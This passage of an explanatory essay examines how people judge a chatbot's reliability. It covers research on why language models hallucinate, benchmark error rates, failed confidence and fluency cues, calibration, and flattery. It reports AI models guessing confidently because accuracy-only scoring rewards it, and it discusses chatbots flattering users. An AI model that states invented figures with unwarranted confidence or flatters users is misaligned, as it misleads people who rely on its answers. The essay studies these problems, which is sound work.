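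*Trustworthy Tricksters* reviews findings from memory experiments, which don't use the cards. People remember cheats well where they expect cooperation, but remember trustworthy people particularly well where cheating is common. This suggests that people generally tend to remember whatever is unexpected, rather than having a special mechanism for remembering cheats. The 2010 results still show that expecting honest mistakes changes how people check a rule, whether or not a special mechanism is responsible.

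### From broken exchanges to false statements

A volunteer who assigns a child to the wrong school has broken a rule, whereas a friend who is wrong about dehumidifiers has said something false. The finding about accidents would apply to the friend only if people treated being told something as a kind of exchange. This is plausible for the salesman, who earns a commission and owes the shopper sound advice in return, but less so for a friend who gets nothing for offering an opinion.

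What the speaker owes also matters. If the friend owes the shopper only her sincere opinion, her mistake doesn't break any agreement, so the experiments don't apply to it. If she owes the shopper the truth, she resembles the absent-minded volunteers.

The theory's reason for disregarding accidents would also have to apply to informants. An accidental failure to pay does little to predict whether someone will exploit you later, but an honest mistake often predicts further mistakes. A friend who is wrong about cold rooms this winter will probably be wrong about them next winter. People therefore have good reason to keep track of honest errors, and three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate. This seems the strongest reason to doubt that insensitivity to accidents carries over to informants in any simple way.

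Honest mistakes would go unnoticed only if people also lacked another mechanism for catching them. On Cosmides and colleagues' account, the man who asks a chatbot about his two medicines might check the answer as carefully for an honest mistake as for a lie, because he faces a danger. The shopper risks only wasted money and a mould problem. If the account is right and extends to statements, people should be better at checking for honest errors about drug interactions than about household appliances.

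The closest evidence comes from the puzzles about the prince and Mr Bianchi, because both involve checking whether a speaker's claim is true. The prince has an obvious reason to deny unemployment. Mr Bianchi may just have failed to repair the machine, yet 12 of the 21 students in the most favourable version knew how to check his claim. So people can look for an honest mistake when they have read a story that shows what it would look like. The shopper has no such story about the 2°C figure, and nobody has told her to check it.

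None of these experiments varied only whether a false statement would be a lie or an honest mistake. This would be easy to test. Participants could check the claim "if I recommend a machine for cold rooms, it works at 5°C", using cards for a machine the adviser recommends, one he doesn't, one that works at 5°C and one that ices up. Half would learn that the adviser earns a commission on every machine he recommends, and half that he is honest but relies on an old brochure that lists too many machines as suitable. Both advisers would then err in the same direction, by recommending unsuitable machines. If participants chose the right cards less often for the honest adviser, the insensitivity to honest mistakes would extend to informants. If they did equally well for both, it might be limited to exchanges, or to errors that could fall in either direction.

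## Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

A shopper who finds no motive behind a chatbot's answer may still suspect an honest mistake. To recognise one, she has to judge whether the chatbot is reliable on the subject, and how well she can do that depends partly on how its errors arise.

### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

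They trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to continue text. Spelling follows patterns that recur on nearly every page, so the model learns it well. A birthday follows no pattern, so the model can reliably get it right only if the date was somewhere in the training text. But it will have learned that a date comes after "was born on", so it produces one.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often this should happen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things that appeared only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. If many birthdays appear only once in a text, many others are probably missing from it. The estimate would hold even if the training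 text had no errors, though real text has many.

More generally, they prove that, under certain conditions, a model's error rate when producing statements is at least roughly twice what it would be when sorting an even mix of valid and invalid ones. A model that would missort 10% of such a mix of statements about birthdays should therefore get at least about 20% wrong when it produces its own.

In the second stage, developers try to train these errors away, but the usual way of scoring models makes this harder. Suppose a test has 100 questions and gives no credit for "I don't know". A model can reliably answer 60 of them, and its best guess at each of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right.

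| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always answers** | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |
| **Admits ignorance** | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Under the usual scoring, guessing comes out four points ahead but gives 36 false answers. Real models can differ in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would choose the older model.

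Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The researchers suggest telling the model in advance how many points it will lose for an error. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

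In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to reduce wrong answers on SimpleQA. Each of four frontier models answered every question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use it.

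On this account, the reward for guessing makes the chatbot more likely to give the shopper a temperature, which is likely to be wrong because the chatbot lacks the relevant fact. This doesn't excuse developers, because they can score their own models however they like, and the newer OpenAI model shows that a model can learn to decline to answer.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations. One is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement. The other is a mathematical proof that no language model can match the truth on every question. OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. The proof and OpenAI's claim can both be true, since a model that declines avoids stating a falsehood even though it hasn't given the right answer.

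### How often current models are wrong

Error rates depend heavily on what a test counts. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, reports three figures for its AA-Omniscience test. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the percentage of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. The index adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100.

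In results from late 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54. If the rate in the title of Voss's (2026) *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* is correct, Carbon's other figures can be calculated from it and the index.

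| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 56% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 2% |
| Declined | about 10% | about 42% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 4.2% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | about 24% | about 3% |

The last row matters most to someone who already has an answer. On this test, the model that got more questions right was also much more likely to be wrong when it answered. Similarly, earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy (57%) but an index of only 20, according to Artificial Analysis, which means it got about 37% of the questions wrong. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* describes the test as 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law and health, so a shopper asking about appliances shouldn't expect the same rates.

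A model has more chances to make mistakes in a longer conversation. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, in which models answered 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Newer models may well do better.

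On HalluHard's research questions, web search cut Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%. It was less effective against claims that the cited source didn't support, whose rate fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. A reader who only checks that the linked page exists can rule out a faulty reference but not an unsupported claim.

Models can also be inconsistent on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how consistently a model answers easy questions correctly. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4%. One correct answer from a model is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than one from a calculator.

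### Cues that stop working

A cue to competence is useful only if it changes when the source moves from a question it can answer to one it can't. The usual cues often do this with people. A repairer who can explain why a dehumidifier's coils ice up has probably handled enough machines to know roughly when it happens, or at least where to look it up, so her explanation is a good reason to trust what she says about the timing.

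Kalai and colleagues' account suggests that whether a language model gets a fact right depends more on how often the fact appears in the training text than on how close it is to other facts the model has learned. Thousands of pages explain icing in dehumidifiers, but the lowest operating temperature of a particular dehumidifier may appear only in its manual. A model may therefore explain icing correctly and get the temperature wrong, even though the two questions seem closely related to a shopper. Expertise on a related topic is probably the most misleading cue here, because it works so well for judging people.

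For the same reason, she can't tell from the chatbot's general record how far to trust it on exact specifications. She could keep a separate record for those, but she would have to look up the right answers, and then she would hardly need the chatbot.

She can learn even less from fluency. People often hesitate or become vague at the edge of their knowledge, but a model's grammar stays good there because the first stage of training is best at teaching recurring patterns such as grammar. Later training can make the problem worse, since the people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

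Checking whether an answer is plausible catches only glaring errors, because a model trained to continue text tends to produce the sort of figure that belongs in the sentence. Someone who doesn't know Kalai's birthday can reject 30 February, but 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one.

Asking the same question again may help more than any of these. The three different birthdays showed that the model was guessing, and the consistency check, in which a model answers twice, uses the same idea. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, however, Claude Opus 4.5 still answered about 20% of questions wrongly after the check, compared with 30% before.

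### How a claim changes trust in its source

People also use what a source says to judge how reliable it is. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, had 131 people rate the reliability of various sources from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim from each. One source, Michael, was described as either a nurse or a drug addict, and his advice for a severe cough was either to drink plenty of fluids, which people would expect, or to take Valium, which they wouldn't.

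Expected claims raised the ratings by an average of 0.45 points, and unexpected claims lowered them by 1.12. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 other people, expected claims raised the ratings by 0.51, but unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2, a drop too uncertain to distinguish from no change. So there is better evidence that people rate a source higher for saying what they expect than that they rate it lower for surprising them.

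The effect can carry over to a new topic. In a third experiment, with 416 people, Michael gave one of his cough remedies and then said that a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Nobody asked the participants how reliable he was. Across this and similar stories, they found the second claim 0.64 points more convincing when the first claim was expected. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this difference came from added trust and how much from lost trust, because neither group differed conclusively from people who had read only the second claim.

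Collins and colleagues compare their results with two mathematical models. In the simpler one, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one effectively tosses a coin. Suppose a listener is 60% sure that a source is reliable. If she thought its claim 70% likely to be true before hearing it, her confidence in the source should rise to 68%. If she thought the claim only 20% likely, her confidence should fall to 38%. If she thought it 50% likely, her confidence should stay at 60%.

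The simple model doesn't account for how people in these experiments became less inclined to believe a claim when it came from an unreliable source, as if they thought such a source was wrong more often than chance. But the model does show how the figure of 2°C can affect the shopper's trust in the chatbot. If she has no idea whether the dehumidifier works at that temperature, she learns nothing about the chatbot from its answer. If 2°C sounds about right to her, she will trust the chatbot more, even if the answer is false.

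An error lowers trust only if somebody notices it. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's last 100 answers to a user were wrong and she noticed four. It would seem to her to be right 96% of the time. The four were probably on subjects she already knew well, so she has learned to be careful where she least needs the chatbot's help. She may trust it fully on dehumidifiers, for example, because she knows too little about them to notice its mistakes.

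### Aversion to algorithms and preference for them

There is evidence that people judge a machine harshly once they see it make errors. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five studies of what they called algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether to stake their earnings on a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

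In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019, people making estimates and forecasts, such as how popular a song would become, followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This preference, which the researchers called algorithm appreciation, weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than other people did, which made them less accurate.

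The results are compatible because the participants had seen different things. Logg and her colleagues gave participants a labelled piece of advice but no record of the algorithm's mistakes. Dietvorst and his colleagues found the strongest aversion among people who had watched the algorithm make mistakes. People seem to expect a lot of a machine and lower their opinion sharply when it visibly fails. The choice they face also matters, since many people are reluctant to give up their own judgement.

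Both sets of experiments used numerical forecasts, so they are an imperfect guide to chatbots. If the pattern carries over, users' trust in a chatbot will depend largely on whether they find out about its errors. Everyone can see whether a forecast was right once its date arrives, but the shopper may never learn that 2°C was wrong. If the machine ices up in January, she might blame a faulty part or the damp, and she would then remain as trusting as someone who had never seen the chatbot fail.

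If the shopper did find out that the chatbot had invented a temperature, a sharp loss of confidence in it would not necessarily be the right response. In Dietvorst's studies, such a loss led people to abandon the better forecaster. The invented temperature is good evidence that the chatbot may invent other specifications, but much weaker evidence against its explanation of why coils ice up, so she would overcorrect if she stopped using it altogether.

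### Relying on wrong answers

Several recent experiments have tested what people do with a language model's wrong answers. In one, reported by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in 2025, 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. They relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when it added an explanation. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. This supports Sperber and colleagues' idea that people check content as well as sources, though contradictions are unusually easy to spot.

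In experiments that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in 2025, people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

These people might have lacked the knowledge to do better. Knowledge mattered less in Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's 2026 experiments, which used reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. People with access to the assistant did better than people working alone when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. At least some of them could presumably have solved the puzzles by themselves, so people who can check an answer don't necessarily do so.

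Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case the sanctions exceeded $110,000. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes and has every reason to do so. But the count doesn't measure how often lawyers miss such errors, since it leaves out the citations they caught before filing, and some of the rise must reflect greater use of AI. It also includes only errors that somebody noticed, and in court the other side gains by finding them, while the shopper has no opponent to check her chatbot's answers.

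None of this shows that people ignore competence. In Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, 115 people chatted with a language model about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the model to show different levels of warmth and competence. For the other 57, they varied two kinds of empathy, recognising what someone feels and sharing the feeling.

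Going from the lowest level of competence to the highest raised trust by 2.31 points on a seven-point scale. The same change raised trust by 0.60 for warmth and by about 0.50 for the recognising kind of empathy. The sharing kind had no significant effect. This is some evidence that people don't care mainly about whether a source seems friendly, at least when the source is a chatbot.

However, the comparison is rough, because competence and empathy were varied in separate groups and the lowest level of competence may have changed the chatbot more drastically than the lowest level of empathy. Trust rose by 1.97 points from low to medium competence, but by only 0.34 from medium to high. People may be good at rejecting a chatbot that seems plainly incapable and much less sensitive to differences among those that seem capable. Participants also rated their trust without having to find the chatbot's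 errors, so the ratings reflect how competent it appeared. The shopper's chatbot would probably have scored well, because a false operating temperature doesn't make an answer look less capable.

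## Whether confidence still signals knowledge

A chatbot can seem capable partly because it sounds sure, even where a friend would hesitate. The "confidence heuristic" is psychologists' term for the rule of thumb that a more confident speaker probably knows more. The rule often works well between people, but it depends on something making them admit their doubts.

### Why it can make sense to believe a confident speaker

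J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in 1995 with a mathematical model. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018), Pulford, Colman and colleagues explain it with two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing between a Thai and an Italian restaurant. Both would prefer the Thai food, but only Ava knows anything about the restaurants, because her sister has eaten at both. The worst outcome for either friend is to disagree and not eat together. Ava will probably sound more confident than Ben, so he does well to follow her even if she never mentions her sister.

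In the model, people express confidence in proportion to how sure they are, and listeners find confident statements more persuasive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ava is 90% sure the Thai restaurant is better, while her friend Ben is 60% sure the Italian one is. Each is right as often as their confidence implies, and their evidence is independent. Ava's evidence gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the Thai restaurant, and Ben's gives odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying them gives 6 to 1, or an 86% probability that the Thai restaurant is better. This calculation always favours the more confident friend's choice, so the two can pick the better-supported restaurant without explaining their reasons.

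Neither friend would gain by exaggerating. If Ben claimed to be 95% sure, they would go to the Italian restaurant, which has only a 14% chance of being better, and he would have to eat there too. But a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years profits if the customer believes him. Thomas and McFadyen's result applies only when speaker and listener want the same outcome.

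Pulford and colleagues tested the idea in three experiments. In the first, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One partner had a good computer-generated likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one, and neither could see the other's. They earned 40p each if both picked the right person, 20p each if both picked the same wrong person, and nothing if they disagreed. After talking to their better-informed partners, students with a poor likeness picked the right person 60% of the time, compared with 7% for people who worked alone with a poor likeness in a pilot study. The better-informed partners did slightly worse after talking than people with good likenesses in the pilot, picking the right person 66% of the time rather than 73%.

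The students could discuss details of the faces, such as ears and hairstyles, so some may have responded to reasons rather than confidence. In the second experiment, 82 people compared the sizes of simple shapes, which are harder to argue about. The better-informed partner's choice prevailed on 86% of trials and the other partner's on 8%.

In the third experiment, some pairs talked face to face and others used instant messages. Pulford and colleagues expected the messages to work less well because they carry no tone of voice or facial expression, but found no significant difference. Timing may have helped the messages work. The better-informed partner was the first to suggest an answer on 73% of trials, and students who more often suggested an answer first were more persuasive, even when their evidence was weak. A shopper who asks a chatbot a question usually has no answer to suggest, so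 the chatbot suggests one first whether or not it has good information.

People also rely on confidence when it misleads them. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One made reasonably accurate estimates, and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. The advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable students thought each adviser was and, in the third experiment, how often they thought each had been right.

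Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation allowed a high degree of certainty. A reflective shopper might therefore distrust a very confident forecast of next winter's weather but still accept an operating temperature of 2°C, because a well-informed person could know that for certain.

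### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error hurts a confident witness more than a hesitant one, which suggests that people don't simply prefer confident speakers. In a study described in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted some doubt. In half of the versions, the witness also put a thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim had.

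Students found the sure witness more credible than the doubtful one when they read about no mistake, but less credible when they read about a mistake. A prosecution witness who had been doubtful and wrong was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as one who had been sure and made no mistake.

In a second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. At first, they believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. Since both had made a mistake, the participants must have considered how sure each witness had been. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) conclude from two similar experiments that people rely on confidence only until they learn how well a particular speaker's confidence matches their accuracy.

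Bayes' rule supports this way of judging witnesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of witnesses are careful and 20% are bluffers. When they sound sure, careful witnesses are right 95% of the time and bluffers 60%. When they admit doubt, both are right 60% of the time. If a listener knows nothing else about a witness, a confident claim is 88% likely to be right. After one confident mistake, the probability that the witness is careful falls from 80% to 33%, and the next confident claim is only 72% likely to be right. If the witness had admitted doubt about the mistaken claim, the next confident claim would still be 88% likely to be right.

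Adults seem to need their full attention to reason like this. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue to their credibility* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) describes a later experiment by Tenney's group in which two witnesses disagreed about who had hit a ball through a window. Both seemed equally sure who had hit it, but one was also sure the ball was red, while the other thought it was "maybe" blue. When adults learned that the ball was white, they switched to the witness who had admitted doubt about its colour. Children aged five and six kept believing the witness who had been sure of everything, and so did adults whom the researchers had distracted. A shopper reading an answer on her phone while comparing prices may be more like the distracted adults.

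People can also invent a justification for someone's confidence. In a pilot study, Birch and colleagues showed children a woman confidently naming the picture in a box she hadn't looked into. Some children decided that she must have peeked, so the researchers began telling children that her answers were wrong. The shopper might similarly assume that the chatbot has checked the manual. Her guess is more reasonable than the children's, since many chatbots can search the web, but she would still need to find out whether this one did.

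### What confidence costs the speaker

Vullioud, Clément, Mercier and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that speakers who sound confident commit themselves more strongly to what they say, and so risk greater harm to their reputation, or some more direct penalty, if it turns out to be unreliable. On their account, this is why confidence might be worth believing even when the speaker's and listener's interests differ. The assurance view of testimony also holds that speakers take responsibility for their claims, but here the listener's reason for believing is what the speaker stands to lose.

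A calculation shows how this could discourage unwarranted confidence. Suppose a speaker gains 1 unit when someone believes her confident claim and loses 10 if that person discovers it was false. If people discover every false claim, she benefits on average from sounding confident only when she is more than 90% likely to be right. If they discover half, the threshold falls to 80%. If they discover only one in ten, her expected loss never exceeds her gain, so she can sound sure of anything. The penalty therefore protects listeners only if they discover enough of the false claims.

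In the first three of Vullioud and colleagues' four experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident speaker and an unconfident one. They were more likely to follow the confident speaker, but trusted the unconfident speaker more after learning that the advice was bad. The last two experiments also tested speakers who differed in competence. Participants followed the competent speaker as well, but when the advice failed, they lost more trust in the confident speaker than in the competent one.

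Vullioud and colleagues predicted this difference because the confident speaker had persuaded people by making a commitment. But participants may only have been updating their beliefs about who knew what. One mistake is stronger evidence against someone whose only credential was sounding sure than against someone people have other reasons to think competent. Either way, speakers who expect to lose trust after a confident mistake have a reason to admit their doubts.

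So the competence check depends partly on a motive. Ben admits he is unsure because he wants a good dinner too, and a witness may admit doubt because she wants people to keep believing her. Without a reason like these, a speaker's confidence may not match her knowledge. A source that gains nothing by misleading the shopper may also lose nothing by being wrong. If the shopper learns that a chatbot earns no commission, that rules out one reason for it to sound too sure, but it doesn't show that anything prevents it from doing so.

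People don't always admit doubt, even when they have reasons to. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) gave people a difficult mental task and told half of them they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. That half became more confident than the rest, even in the beliefs they reported privately. An adviser who has persuaded himself in this way isn't lying, so a listener looking for a lie would miss his exaggeration.

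*Trust is a two way street* describes the relationship between confidence and accuracy as weak to nonexistent. This seems to conflict with Pulford and colleagues' results, but their students received good evidence on some trials and poor evidence on others, so each had a clear reason to be more confident on some trials than on others. A listener comparing two strangers may instead be comparing a bold person with a timid one. Even in the shape experiments, students with weak evidence were more persuasive if they had dominant personalities.

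Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2018), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability*, propose that the consequences of overconfidence depend on whether someone expresses it verbally or nonverbally. It is easier to hold a salesman to the words "I'm certain" than to a firm nod. A chatbot's plain statement that a machine works at 2°C falls somewhere between the two, because it sounds sure without explicitly claiming certainty.

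### Calibration

A source is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true. The table shows four imaginary chatbots that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Chatbot | Stated confidence and results | Average gap | Does its confidence help to pick out the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% sure of all 100, with 70 right | 0 points | No |
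| B | 90% sure of 50, with 45 right; 50% sure of 50, with 25 right | 0 points | Yes |
| C | 95% sure of all 100, with 70 right | 25 points | No |
| D | 99% sure of 50, with 45 right; 85% sure of 50, with 25 right | 22 points | Yes, although it is overconfident |

Researchers call the average gap between confidence and accuracy the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. D's gaps are 9 and 35 points, so its average is 22.

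Good calibration alone doesn't make a source useful. A is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help the shopper decide which answers to check. D overstates its confidence, but she could learn from experience that its "85% sure" means about 50%. She could also learn that C's answers are right about 70% of the time, but she still wouldn't know which ones to doubt.

### What users infer from a model's answers

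A language model may contain information about its own reliability that its answers don't convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. For trivia questions, the measure was the probability the model gave to "true" when judging its own answer. Across two experiments, 301 people who couldn't see these probabilities read a model's explanations of its answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

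Steyvers and colleagues found that users tended to be too confident in the model's answers, and they call the difference between users' confidence and the model's internal confidence the "calibration gap". Users' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did, a difference they call the "discrimination gap". A chatbot could therefore have low internal confidence in 2°C and still give the shopper a sentence that looks as reliable as any other.

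The choice of questions may have made people look more credulous than they are in daily life. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover a wide range of the models' internal confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who expected more typical questions would have had some reason to expect better answers. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling which answers were right.

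In the second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were, producing nine kinds of explanation. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded surer or was longer, although the extra length was no sign of accuracy. Length is often a sign of accuracy when a person is explaining, because someone who knows nothing about a subject soon runs out of things to say, but a language model can keep producing text.

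Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Users evidently pay attention to expressions of doubt, so part of the problem is how the models word their answers. The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, but users of newer models still see the words rather than the internal probabilities.

### Doubt in words and numbers

Hedged wording is hard to interpret even between people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people use "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People may also hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status. An employee who tells her boss that a figure "might be wrong" may be certain that it is. Numbers can also mislead, because people often round them and a model can produce "95% sure" without having calculated anything.

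Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 papers about "verbalized uncertainty", where a model expresses its confidence in words or numbers. In 78% of the papers, researchers simply prompted the model to state how sure it was. Only 19% dealt with doubts expressed naturally within the answer, as in ordinary conversation.

They also tested whether such statements stay consistent by giving six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imaginary situations. The models played, for example, an employee who wanted to impress a boss or a suspect trying to avoid suspicion. How well their confidence matched their accuracy varied widely between situations, and the calibration error reached 44% in the worst cases. Some models used words such as "certainly" mainly with right answers, while others used them more with wrong ones.

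This suggests that models partly learn where people usually express doubt, rather than when the models are likely to be wrong. Newspapers, for instance, often quote people who are "100%" certain. Later training can add to the problem. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that reward models, which score answers in place of human raters during training, gave hedged statements negative scores.

They also describe a test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025, in which chatbots had to identify news articles from extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged answer was wrong, about 89% of its wrong answers had no hedge. The shopper might reasonably take a hedge as a reason to check, but in a test like this she could have inferred very little from the lack of one.

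### Current models and visible errors

Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not reveal whether it knows the answer. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel of Carnegie Mellon University describes a study that asked people and four language models how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting football results. Both the people and the models tended to be overconfident. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It*, people adjusted their confidence after doing badly, but the models did not.

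Newer models may do better, and some now decline many questions they can't answer, which is a crude way of expressing doubt. But going by Artificial Analysis's results on difficult questions, a reader should have been about 76% confident in a plain statement from Claude Fable 5.1 and 97% confident in the same statement from Gemini 4 Carbon. A reader therefore can't judge an unhedged answer by its wording alone, though these figures don't measure how well either model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

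If users treat chatbots as the mock jurors treated witnesses, a confident error should make them more suspicious of later confident answers. But the experimenters told the jurors about the mistake, whereas users have to find mistakes themselves, and research that Ulmer and colleagues cite suggests that people who know about hallucinations examine answers closely only when a lot is at stake. If the shopper discovered that 2°C was wrong, she would have good reason to stop treating the chatbot's confident tone as a sign that it has the relevant specification.

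The shopper's suspicion wouldn't make the chatbot more careful, whereas a salesman might be more careful for fear of losing her trust. Kalai and colleagues suggest penalizing models for wrong answers, which could make them somewhat more restrained, much as the risk to a reputation restrains a speaker. If a model had learned to hold back when unsure, a plain answer from it would again be evidence that it knew something, but the shopper would have to know which developers had trained their models that way.

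## Whether flattery works when the flatterer has nothing to gain

Suppose the shopper describes her plan for drying out the basement, and the chatbot calls it excellent before answering her question. If the salesman had said this, she would probably wonder what he wanted to sell her. She can't see what the chatbot would gain from the compliment, so she may take it as an honest opinion.

In his 1964 book *Ingratiation*, the social psychologist Edward E. Jones described what psychologists call the ingratiator's dilemma. The more a flatterer needs something from someone, the more reason he has to flatter her, but the more reason she has to doubt him. A salesman who hasn't sold anything all month is in the worst position, because he is visibly desperate to please. A source with no apparent stake seems to escape the dilemma.

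Praise from a flatterer with nothing to gain might work for two reasons. The listener may believe it because she sees no motive behind it, or because it is pleasant to hear. If she believes it because she sees no motive, showing her one should remove most of the effect, and an onlooker should find the praise as believable as she does. If she believes it because it is pleasant, some of the effect should remain even when she sees a motive, and the onlooker should be harder to convince because the compliment gives him no pleasure.

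### Flattery from people

Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people evaluated the flatterer's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked the flatterer. It worked less well when the attempt was transparent, which suggests that people discount praise when they can see its purpose. But most of the benefit was in liking, and people can like someone without believing his compliments.

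Roos Vonk's *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002) compared people who received flattery with people who only watched. The recipients judged the flatterer more favourably, and Vonk argued that this was because they wanted to think well of themselves. This supports the view that flattery works by pleasing the recipient, because the flatterer's motive was the same whoever was judging him. But recipients may also know more about whether the praise is deserved. A woman who knows she prepared her presentation carefully has evidence for the praise that an onlooker lacks.

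In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested praise with an obvious motive. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they did the research, 55 students received a blatantly flattering leaflet from an invented department store. The researchers measured the students' instant reactions to the store and their considered opinions, then asked again three days later. When the students had time to think, they took the store's motive into account and rated it lower. But their favourable first reaction persisted alongside the corrected opinion and, according to the abstract published by the American Marketing Association, had more influence than that opinion on what followed.

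Medical Economics reports that the effect was stronger in students who had engaged in self-criticism and weaker in those who had affirmed their own worth. We would expect this if a compliment works by meeting a need to feel good about oneself. It is hard to see why self-criticism would matter if the students had overlooked the store's motive.

Still, the students were rating a shop, and someone can like a shop more for praising her taste without believing the praise. This may be the greater risk for the woman with the damp basement. She might dismiss the chatbot's compliment about her plan but still think better of the chatbot, and so be less inclined to check its figure of 2°C.

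### Praise from a computer

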